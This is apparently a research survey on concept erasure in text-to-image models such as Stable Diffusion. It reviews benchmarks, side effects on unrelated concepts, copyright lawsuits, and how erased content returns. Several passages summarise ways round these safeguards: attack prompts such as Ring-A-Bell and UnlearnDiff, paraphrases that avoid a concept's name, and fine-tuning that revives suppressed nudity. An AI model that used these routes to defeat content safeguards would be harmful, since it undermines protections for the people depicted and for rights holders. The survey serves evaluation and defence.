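For the privacy part of *T2ISafety*, Li and colleagues used 297 prompts about public figures, 50 about identity documents and 299 about intellectual property. The table gives the percentage of unprotected models' images that ImageGuard classified as safe.

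| Model | Public figures | Identity documents | Intellectual property | All privacy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 55.6 |
| SDXL | 62.1 | 90.0 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3-medium | 18.7 | 40.4 | 53.2 | 34.0 |
| PixArt-alpha | 25.9 | 85.0 | 45.6 | 35.6 |
| HunyuanDiT | 41.3 | 88.5 | 63.7 | 50.9 |

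Stable Diffusion 3 did worst on public figures, with about four in five images unsafe. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the developers built in protection, because a model that draws faces badly would also score well. Show-o (74.2%) and LlamaGen (72.0%), two generators with a different design, had higher overall scores than SDXL, which Li and colleagues call the top performer. Small gaps between scores mean little, because ImageGuard's privacy judgments matched those of human annotators only moderately (0.606, where 1 is perfect).

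### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of erasure on protected material. It tests seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters and three kinds of toxic content (nudity, violence and disturbing images).

Each concept has 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote about 10,000 of them in English by combining the concept with settings, clothes and actions, such as Pikachu in a medieval knight's armour. Another 5,000 are translations into five languages, and the Ring-A-Bell attack supplied the last 1,000. The benchmark scores six dimensions:

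- Faithfulness: how often the target still appears, and how good the images look.
- Alignment: how well images follow their prompts, including the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept.
- Pinpoint-ness: whether the model can still draw the 100 dictionary entries that CLIP considers closest to the target.
- Multilingual robustness: how often the target appears with translated prompts.
- Attack robustness: how often it appears with the Ring-A-Bell prompts.
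- Efficiency: time, memory and storage.

RECELER trains a small add-on module with ESD's loss and uses masks to limit the module's effect to the target concept. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw a substitute for the target concept, while also training it on other concepts so that it doesn't forget them.

The next table shows the percentage of images in each category in which the target still appeared. The last two columns cover all categories and show the percentage of images that contained the requested nearby concept and the method's average rank over nine measures, where 1 is best.

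| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Toxic content | Nearby concepts drawn | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 62.8 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 59.2 | – |
| SLD | 1.2 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 50.2 | 3.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2 | 41.3 | 33.0 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 3.7 |
| ESD | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 34.3 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 2.8 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
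| RECELER | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 27.2 | 31.6 | 3.3 |
| MACE | 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 34.4 | 30.6 | 4.9 |

Celebrities were the easiest category to keep out, probably because little in a prompt besides the name identifies them. Once the name has no effect, a prompt about Ariana Grande on a velvet couch could describe any woman on a couch. The face detector also counts a blurred or distorted face as a successful removal. Translating the prompts weakened the protection in one case. With Concept Ablation, celebrities appeared in 2.2% of images from English prompts and 12.8% of images from translated ones.

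Results for characters depended heavily on the method. Mickey Mouse appeared in 84.1% of the original model's images, 53.1% with SLD, 45.9% with Concept Ablation and about 1% with ESD or UCE. The low rates come from tests where the prompt named the character and each model erased only one character. UCE did far worse on the copyright prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, where one model had to suppress the whole category and the prompts could also describe a character's appearance.

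The style scores are harder to interpret. A vision-language model scored both styles and characters by comparing each image with three that the original model had made from the same prompt. It detected about 83% of the characters and styles present in a set of labelled images, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. But it can also count subject matter as style. For a prompt about Édouard Manet sitting at a café, it detected his style partly because the man in the picture had a beard and a hat.

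The choice of artists also limits what we can infer about legal risk from the style scores. Monet, Manet, Renoir, Cézanne and Van Gogh make up half the list, and all had died by the end of 1926, so their paintings are out of copyright almost everywhere.

Toxic content looks the hardest to suppress, and Moon and colleagues conclude that no method reduced it substantially. That understates RECELER's effect, since it removed 58% of the flagged images. The comparison with other categories is also uneven, because each model had to suppress all three toxic themes at once. Q16, the detector used for these images, also flags some harmless ones, and no suppression method can remove those false alarms.

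No method came first on all nine measures. RECELER was best at removing targets and resisting attacks, but worst at drawing the rest of a prompt that named the erased concept. UCE has the best average rank, although it came sixth of seven at removing the target. The average favors methods that change the model little, and the unprotected model itself would come second, behind UCE, if it were ranked the same way. A company should therefore choose a method by the measures it cares about rather than by average rank.

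Much of the trade-off is that erasing one concept can damage neighbouring ones. The original model drew a banana in eight of ten attempts, but in only two after ESD erased Pikachu and one after RECELER did. Pikachu and bananas are both yellow, and the edits evidently removed more than the character. Erasing Mickey Mouse with ESD, UCE, RECELER or MACE also removed Minnie Mouse completely. The benchmark counts this as damage, but a company trying to avoid Disney characters would probably welcome it.

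### How many names can one model lose?

Each model in the benchmark has had one character removed, but a company needs to remove all of them from a single model. Computing time need not be an obstacle, since UCE took about six seconds per concept, although Selective Amnesia took 476 hours. It is harder to prevent the edits from interfering with each other and with what the model should keep.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues introduced MACE and compared it with other methods by erasing 1, 5, 10 and then 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With UCE, the celebrities meant to be kept quickly became less recognizable once more than ten others were erased. Concept Ablation and SLD preserved them mainly because they erased so little. When 100 celebrities were erased, MACE best balanced removing them with preserving the rest.

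Lu and colleagues also erased 100 artists' styles and tried to preserve 100 others. The first two columns below give CLIPScores for prompts naming the erased and preserved artists, respectively. A good method lowers the first score and keeps the second unchanged. The last two columns give results for ordinary COCO captions.

| Method | Erased artists | Preserved artists | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
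| Unprotected | 29.6 | 28.9 | 14.0 | 31.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 29.3 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 31.3 |
| ESD-x | 20.9 | 21.2 | 15.2 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 21.3 | 25.7 | 77.7 | 19.2 |
| MACE | 22.6 | 28.6 | 12.7 | 29.5 |

ESD-x damaged the preserved artists as much as the erased ones. UCE badly degraded ordinary pictures, with FID rising from 14.0 to 77.7. The original UCE study found little such damage after the same number of erasures, but its researchers preserved 900 other artists. The length of the preserve list probably explains much of the difference. If so, the number of names developers can erase without this damage depends on how thoroughly they specify what the model should keep, and they can't list everything.

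Later work has made large edits faster and more precise. *SPEED* (2025) describes a method that erases 100 concepts in five seconds. Like ACE, it restricts the edit to directions that should not affect the concepts on its preserve list, and it automatically expands that list to cover more of what the model should keep. However, it failed to reduce cartoon characters in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. A company that has to consider every film studio and every public figure would also have far more than 100 names to cover.

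*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) argues that characters and celebrities are hard to remove because they are so closely related to concepts the model should keep, and that no earlier method could remove such narrow concepts robustly while maintaining image quality. The benchmark results suggest that the second claim is too strong when only one character is removed at a time. UCE left characters in only 3.4% of images, and in 2.0% of images from attack prompts, and its models still drew most of the related concepts that the original could draw. However, attacks that use the model's weights might do better, as they did against RECE.

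Evidence on newer generators is mostly anecdotal. *GrOCE* (2025) includes pictures from an attempt to erase Minions from Stable Diffusion 3, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) shows examples with celebrities and copyrighted characters on the same model. Selected pictures can show that erasure is possible, but not how often it fails. Logos have received even less attention. For example, all ten intellectual property targets in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark are characters.

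### Memorised training pictures

An image generator sometimes reproduces a training picture almost exactly, most often one that appeared many times in the data. Erasing the artist's name does not necessarily prevent this. *VisualErase* (2026) explains that many erasure methods redirect what a model draws when the prompt contains text related to the target. If the picture is tied to a title or caption that the method did not cover, a prompt containing that text can still reproduce it.

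In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) used SPM to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then asked for "A painting of starry night." The result still looked like a Van Gogh. They explain that the phrase and the style occur together, so either can evoke the other. The model may also have memorised *The Starry Night* itself, since it is one of the most widely reproduced paintings in the world.

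The benchmarks of Moon, Li and Fuchi check whether a character, style or person is recognisable in generated images, so a low score cannot rule out that the model still stores a near-copy of a protected image. To find out, researchers would have to compare generated images with the training images. Removing duplicates before training is a more direct remedy, but it cannot help a model that has already been trained.

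### What the lawsuits mean for erasure

The leading case over generated characters is Disney and Universal's 2025 suit against Midjourney, which the court has combined with a later suit by Warner Bros. The studios object that Midjourney's models can draw characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, while Midjourney argues that training on such pictures is fair use, as Syzov (2026) reports in *Midjourney*. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to hand over all the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, according to PayAuthors (2026), in *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*. As of mid-October, the court had not ruled on Midjourney's request to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement, which concerns responsibility for copying by others. Midjourney relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court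 decision that limited this kind of liability for internet providers. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Erasure cannot undo copying done during training, so it offers little defence if a court finds the training itself unlawful. It can, however, reduce the number of infringing pictures a service produces from then on. If liability for users' pictures depends on whether a company promoted infringement, a serious effort to erase characters could also count in the company's favour. The studios' lead lawyer has said they do not want to shut Midjourney down but want it to stop copying their films and shows. A model that no longer draws their characters would meet part of that demand.

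### Is a name a good stand-in for infringement?

Erasing names arguably targets the wrong thing. It blocks lawful pictures, such as a parody, a licensed advertisement or the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, and it misses unlawful ones whose prompts never use the name. Fuchi and Takagi tested the second problem with 11 methods and 18 concepts. They had GPT-4o write prompts that avoided the concept's name, and kept those that still made the original model draw it. Some erased concepts came back, so the researchers concluded that people can get around erasure with simple prompts and no technical attack.

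One argument for erasure is that it reduces the risk of legal claims even if it cannot identify infringement. Someone who wants a picture of Mickey Mouse will usually type "Mickey Mouse", and the better erasure methods nearly always stop that request. A company that receives millions of ordinary requests could therefore avoid most of the pictures that might bring a claim, including those requested by users who did not intend to infringe anyone's rights.

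This seems right for a company that mainly wants to reduce its legal risk, but a change to the weights applies to everyone, so it also hinders users with a legitimate reason to draw the character. A service could instead keep the characters in its model and let only customers who hold a licence generate them, but it would have to check for the licence outside the model.

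## What do these methods damage besides their target?

A safety method can spoil pictures unrelated to the unwanted concept. A model edited to prevent nudity, for example, may draw the wrong number of vases. FID and CLIPScore can miss such errors. More detailed tests have found considerable damage, although better training can prevent some of it.

### Wrong details in ordinary pictures

The TIFA benchmark measures how faithfully images follow their prompts. Each prompt is turned into questions with known answers. For "three golden retrievers", the questions might be whether the image shows dogs and how many there are. A vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about objects, colours, counts, activities, positions and other details.

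In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used TIFA to retest eight methods for suppressing sexual content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, DES, retrains the text encoder so that sexual prompts produce embeddings like those of safe prompts. The table shows most of the results, along with those for SAGE, the team's improvement on DES. Attack success is an average over four kinds of attack and the sexual prompts from I2P.

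| Version | Attack success | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.6% | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.9 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.5 |
| SLD, medium setting | 59.8% | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.9 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.7 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.9 |
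| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 |

DES lowered the original model's TIFA score by 6.2%, and its score on TIFA's food questions fell from 84.1 to 71.1. The usual measures barely show this damage, since FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23 and CLIPScore fell by only one point.

Yousaf and colleagues call this gap an illusion of high utility. That seems fair for FID, but CLIPScore ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD. A one-point loss in CLIPScore looks small only to someone unfamiliar with the scale. CLIPScore doesn't show where the damage is, however, since DES's images scored about the same in every category, including food.

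Damaging the model doesn't always make it safe either. Safe-CLIP, which also retrains the text encoder, had the lowest TIFA score in the table, and 38% of attacks still succeeded against it.

### How DES loses details and SAGE restores them

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder. As training moves unsafe prompts towards safe ones, the embeddings of harmless prompts also crowd together. To measure this, they scale the embeddings $z^{(i)}$ of $B$ harmless prompts to length 1 and take the average squared distance from their mean $\bar{z}$:

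$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z^{(i)} - \bar{z}\|_2^2$$

Two embeddings at right angles have a spread of 0.5. If training narrows the angle to 60 degrees, the spread falls to 0.25, and the denoising network has less to distinguish the two prompts by.

DES reduced the spread of prompts to 0.80 of its original value. AdvUnlearn reduced it further, to 0.72, and also lost more on TIFA. Under DES, the spread fell most for food prompts, to 0.68. DES also lost more accuracy in categories where prompts' nearest neighbours had changed. These correlations cannot show what caused the loss, but SAGE tests the explanation more directly by preventing both the contraction and the change in neighbours.

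SAGE adds two terms to DES's training loss. The first is $\max(0, S_0 - S_\theta)$, where $S_0$ is the original encoder's spread and $S_\theta$ is the new one's, so it penalises the new encoder only if its spread shrinks. The second preserves the pattern of similarities between each harmless prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours.

Preserving the old pattern exactly could also restore links to nudity. Yousaf and colleagues therefore add the embedding of "nudity" to the new embeddings before comparing the patterns. Without this step, the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack rose from 2.8% to 14.0%.

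Most of the damage from DES was avoidable. Adding the first term alone raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, and adding the second alone raised it to 76.0. SAGE, which uses both, scored 75.4 but resisted attacks better than with the second alone.

SAGE did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7 and 12.2% of attacks still succeeded. Changes to the text encoder can't explain the damage from every method, because MACE doesn't modify the encoder and still has a large TIFA loss.

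Covering more harms may also do more unintended damage. When Yousaf and colleagues extended SAGE to violence and illegal activity, its CLIPScore was 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the unprotected model. That drop is larger than the one DES caused when it targeted only sexual content. Yousaf and colleagues give no TIFA score for the extended version.

### Drawing several things together

A prompt such as "a green banana and a brown dog" requires a model to draw both objects and give each the right colour. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which 17 methods had removed nudity. They also rewrote prompts about nudity into harmless ones, such as "a naked man" into "a man", and measured how well the images matched the new prompts. The table shows how ten of the methods changed the scores relative to the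 original model.

| Method | Nudity removed on 200 I2P prompts | Change in composition score | Change on harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
| ResAlign, quality-preserving version | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5.1% | −12.1% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% |
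| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure and good composition consistently trade off against each other. The results for ACE and ResAlign suggest a weaker trade-off, at least for ordinary prompts. It might be stronger under attack, since UCE, which did not harm composition here, resists attacks poorly. ACE also did damage closer to its target, where its score on the harmless rewrites fell by 14.7%.

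AdvUnlearn often left out the first object in a prompt, while SalUn tended to draw repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. AdvUnlearn's FID was 18.48, close to the original model's 17.87, even though its composition score had fallen by more than a third. On average, the methods damaged the handling of spatial relations most, but the original model was already poor at them.

### Concepts that resemble the target

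In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, which tests damage to concepts related to the erased one. For example, they erased the concept of a cat and then asked the model for a tiger, or erased one artist and asked for another with a similar style. They also tested things often mentioned together, such as the sun and the moon. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept.

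| Version | Erased objects (lower is better) | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| RECELER | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE preserved related concepts best, but it also left more of the erased objects recognisable than the other methods did. Pictures of related concepts can also lose quality while staying recognisable. After UCE erased cats, an automatic score for freedom from visible distortions fell from 88 to 72 for pictures of related animals. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also generally preferred the quality of the original model's pictures to that of UCE's.

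Erasure can also move a colour from one object to another. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and then asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant could turn blue. They report that this kind of error increased by 17% to 26%, depending on the method.

In one set of tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing an object reduced the share of other objects that CLIP recognised from 92% to 67% with UCE and to 53% with SPM. Yet SPM was among the least damaging methods when Komaei Koma and colleagues tested the removal of nudity. The damage a method does when removing nudity may therefore be a poor guide to the damage it does when removing an everyday object.

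*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) covers more kinds of target, with 206 concepts in five domains: objects, celebrities, artists' styles, company logos and the seven I2P categories. It tests Concept Ablation, ESD, UCE and MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Forget-Me-Not on version 2.1. Its 13 measures cover erasure, preservation, speed, image quality and bias.

Erasing an object made the model worse at drawing similar objects than unrelated ones. The original model drew both kinds about 94% of the time. MACE lowered the rate to 92% for unrelated objects and 79% for similar ones, and ESD lowered it to 88% and 75%. After some methods erased apples, a request for an orange tended to produce an orange-coloured picture without a recognisable fruit.

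Styles were damaged much more easily. The original model drew unrelated artists' styles recognisably in 67.5% of images. After one artist was erased, that share fell to 62.4% with MACE, 39.7% with UCE and 31.3% with ESD. ESD's FID still improved from 111 to 86, so that score would not have revealed the damage.

Generating a picture also took roughly two to eight times as long, but much of this delay came from how researchers wrote the code. Only Concept Ablation needed more computation per picture.

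### Erased concepts that return

Damage to similar concepts is harder to accept if the model can still generate the target. Wei and colleagues tested whether it can by using descriptions that avoid the concept's name, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for "dog". People who read a sample of the descriptions chose the right concept from five options more than 90% of the time. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased concept, for prompts that named it and for prompts that described it at length.

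| Version | Objects, named | Objects, described | I2P categories, named | I2P categories, described | Logos, named | Logos, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3 | 76.8 | 52.9 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 15.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 29.3 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 26.2 | 37.6 | 33.3 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 18.6 | 34.5 | 10.2 | 10.5 |

MACE almost eliminated objects when the prompt named them, but they still appeared in 29.5% of images when the prompt described them instead. Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially. That conclusion seems too harsh for objects, because the original model drew them from the same descriptions 76.8% of the time. It fits the I2P categories better, where the methods lowered the rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

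The test shows little about whether erasure works for logos, celebrities or styles, because even the original model rarely generates them from a description.

### When reducing one risk increases another

Wei and colleagues also tested whether erasure changes the balance of gender and ethnicity. They generated pictures for a neutral prompt, such as "a person walking down a street", and for the same prompt with "a man" and with "a woman". The gender score is

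$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(I_n^{(i)}, I_m^{(i)}) - f(I_n^{(i)}, I_w^{(i)})\right]$$

where $f$ measures the similarity of two pictures, and $I_n$, $I_m$ and $I_w$ are the pictures for the neutral, male and female prompts. A positive score means that the neutral pictures look more like the pictures of men. The ethnicity scores compare white people with Black and Asian people in the same way.

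Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a gender score of 0.005 when similarity was measured with CLIP. ESD raised this score in all five domains, to between 0.007 and 0.014. All four methods tested on this model raised it when they erased the I2P categories. Erasing those categories with UCE also raised the score for Asian people from 0.021 to 0.035.

This is rather weak evidence of a general problem. The gender test used only 15 sets of prompts, and the scores don't measure how many more men appeared. With a different measure of similarity, two of the four methods lowered the gender score after erasing the I2P categories. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently worsened ethnic bias, but its ethnicity scores were never higher than the original model's. Forget-Me-Not reduced bias on version 2.1, although it barely erased objects.

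The results show that an edit against one risk can change another. This may be because the model associates women with sexual content, so an edit against nudity also changes how it draws women in general. EMMA doesn't test this explanation. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues corrected only racial bias, the gender gap widened.

A developer who removes violence and then checks only for violence would not notice such a change. Each edit should therefore be tested for every risk the developer cares about, including those it was not meant to affect. It may also help to correct the balance in the same edit, as Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues did with UCE, or after it, because a later erasure could undo an earlier correction.

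Erasing several concepts at once doesn't necessarily distort pictures more than erasing one. EraseBench's score for freedom from distortions was 71.9 when Amara and colleagues erased one concept and 71.4 when they erased unrelated concepts with it. The score rose to 78.3 when they erased a concept together with its synonyms, so grouping closely related targets may help.

### Which damage is avoidable?

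SAGE shows that a better training objective can prevent damage to ordinary prompts. A better objective can also prevent damage to things that look like the target. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased "gun" with several methods and checked whether the model could still draw cameras and phones, which resemble guns in shape or appear in similar scenes.

| Version | Cameras still drawn | Phones still drawn | Success of the UnlearnDiff attack |
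|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5% | 98.0% | – |
| ESD | 68.3% | 79.6% | 20% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 93.9% | 36% |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7% | 53.1% | 10% |
| TICoE | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2% |

Co-Erasing learns from pictures of guns as well as text, and it apparently removed features that guns share with cameras. Li, Xiong and colleagues' own method, TICoE, also uses pictures, but it processes them at three scales to separate the gun from things that resemble it. Its text training uses random mixtures of many phrases for the target. TICoE erased guns most thoroughly and preserved cameras and phones best, so the other methods' damage to those objects was not necessary for erasing guns.

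Some damage may be unavoidable when two concepts have more in common than a gun and a camera. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derived a minimum for it. They define the overlap $\kappa$ as the fraction of the target's region in the model's internal activations that other concepts also occupy. Under their assumptions, any erasure must satisfy

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

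Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt can still produce the target, $\gamma$ limits how far activations for other concepts move on average, and $L$ describes how strongly a change in activations can affect the chance that a concept appears. The estimated $\kappa$ is 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles. If $L$ were the same for both, erasing dogs would have to disturb other concepts at least 3.3 times as much as erasing castles.

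Their experiments with 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 support the same conclusion. STEREO almost completely erased its targets but scored only 18 out of 100 for preserving neighbouring concepts, with 32 for castles and 2 for dogs. SEOT scored 85, but its targets reappeared in 24.5% of images from indirect prompts. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, also found a tension between limiting side effects and resisting attacks.

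Preserve lists had the same problem in EraseBench. When Amara and colleagues erased cats, they gradually added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the list. This improved pictures of those animals but didn't remove all the distortions, and cats began to reappear. They show this with sample pictures, so we don't know how often it happens.

The bound applies only to movement in the activations, which need not ruin a picture, and only when an erasure holds for every possible prompt. STEREO scores poorly for castles even though they overlap little with other concepts, which suggests that much of its damage comes from the method itself.

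The choice of neighbours also inflates the estimates of overlap. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and Labradors, which a developer removing dogs would want to remove too. For "horse", mares alone give an overlap of 0.78, and adding the other six neighbours raises it only to 0.81. Donkeys are a fairer test. STEREO did spoil them in the researchers' example, but the overlap between horses and donkeys alone could be much smaller.

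The problem also seems to affect newer models. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that damage grew with overlap on SDXL too. On FLUX, they found that similar concepts were damaged more than others, even though its T5 text encoder showed no measurable overlap for the five targets they checked. Separating concepts in the text encoder may therefore not be enough to prevent the damage.

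They studied only objects. Violent images may overlap with pictures of surgery, contact sports and war, but without an estimate of that overlap, we cannot tell how much damage to such pictures is unavoidable.

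## Does the protection last when a model is trained further?

People often adapt a published image generator by fine-tuning it on their own pictures, such as a company's products or one illustrator's drawings. This can unintentionally bring back content that a safety method suppressed, even when the new pictures are harmless. For example, a model whose developer erased nudity will often generate it again after fine-tuning on pictures that contain none.

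### What harmless training brings back

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues reported this problem in *Unstable Unlearning* (October 2024). They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each model on other content of the same general kind. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. The table gives the percentage of test images that showed the erased content before and after fine-tuning, for five of the methods. Scissorhands, like SalUn, retrains the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept. "Unsafe" covers self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, as classified by Q16.

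| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

UCE's erasures of names and objects survived further training almost intact. Its result for unsafe content is less impressive because about two thirds of those images were already unsafe before the extra training, which left little protection to lose. Iron Man may have returned less often than the celebrities partly because he was the only character erased. With ESD, more of the erased content came back as the number of erased concepts grew.

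Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, found the same effect a few weeks later with pictures less related to the erased content. They used ESD to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which cut the share of images with exposed body parts from 56.5% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures raised the share to 17.8%, and fine-tuning on anime drawings of people, hand-checked for nudity, raised it to 40.0%. Pictures closer to the erased content therefore seem to weaken the protection more, though the Pokémon pictures also weakened it.

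Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on the Pokémon pictures and then prompted it to include a signature. Signatures appeared in 25% of the images, up from 3%. They describe this as suppressed content returning, but FLUX.1's developers have not said how they aligned it, so we don't know whether they tried to suppress signatures.

### Deletion or blocking?

Pokémon pictures cannot teach a model what a naked person looks like. If a model generates nudity again after training on them, it must have retained the ability to generate it, and the erasure must have blocked the usual way of producing it.

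Kim and colleagues also found that unsafe images became more common early in fine-tuning, before the pictures had taken on the cartoon style. When they subtracted the fine-tuning LoRA from the original model instead of adding it, the model drew less nudity, even for a prompt that asked for nudity. The LoRA had apparently learned to reverse the safety change as well as to draw cartoons.

A simplified model helps explain why ordinary training would do this. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider a generator that predicts noise with a single matrix $W$, and assume that erasure has set its output to zero in the directions $C$ that belong to the concept. They prove a lower bound on how strongly further training pulls the matrix back, which depends on how much the new pictures overlap with the concept. In their set-up, however, we can calculate the pull exactly, and the overlap drops out:

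$$P_C\,\nabla_W L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

Here $L$ is the usual squared error in predicting the noise, $P_C$ picks out the erased directions, and $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ is the share of noise in the picture at step $t$. The pull is never zero, because a model that outputs nothing in some directions predicts noise badly there, and training reduces that error. The comparison is loose, since erasure in a real generator depends on the prompt. But it suggests that erasure makes a model slightly worse at predicting noise, and that fine-tuning on almost anything will tend to correct this.

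An erasure can survive fine-tuning even if the model still has the knowledge. UCE only redirects a name to a harmless phrase, which makes it the clearest case of blocking, and RECE's search for other embeddings showed that the knowledge remains. Yet UCE's erasures of names survive fine-tuning better than those of methods that retrain much of the network.

Evidence from other kinds of test also favours blocking. EMMA found that erased things can return when a prompt describes them indirectly. Prompts crafted to recover them can also succeed. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports something similar for models whose last layer is a classifier. Many unlearning methods appeared to work mainly because that layer no longer matched the features beneath it.

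### The SPQR benchmark

*The Illusion of Unlearning* and similar studies established that erased concepts can revive, but they did not combine this with the other things a safety method should do. *SPQR*, first posted in 2025, puts them into one score. Its threat model is an "unintentional attacker": someone who fine-tunes a protected model in the standard way on harmless data, without knowing what the developer removed. The benchmark gives each method four scores, and higher is better for all of them:

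- Safety ($S$) is one minus the harmful rate before fine-tuning, according to NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard.
- Prompt adherence ($P$) is the CLIPScore on harmless prompts, divided by that of the unprotected Stable Diffusion 3.
- Quality ($Q$) is the FID, rescaled so that the worst method tested gets almost 0 and the best almost 1.
- Robustness ($R$) measures how little the harmful rate rises after fine-tuning.

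The total is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{SPQR} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{R}}$$

AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how one weak score pulls this down. It has $S = 0.894$, $P = 0.953$, $Q = 0.780$ and $R = 0.159$, which gives

$$\frac{4}{1.12 + 1.05 + 1.28 + 6.29} = \frac{4}{9.74} = 0.411$$

The ordinary average would be 0.70. Robustness alone accounts for almost two thirds of the denominator, so near-perfect scores on the other three would barely raise the combined score.

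The main test fine-tunes all the U-Net's weights on about 5,000 captioned COCO photographs. The last column gives the robustness score for training a LoRA instead.

| Method | Safety | Prompt adherence | Quality | Robustness | SPQR | Robustness with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.819 |
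| ESD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.866 | 0.950 |
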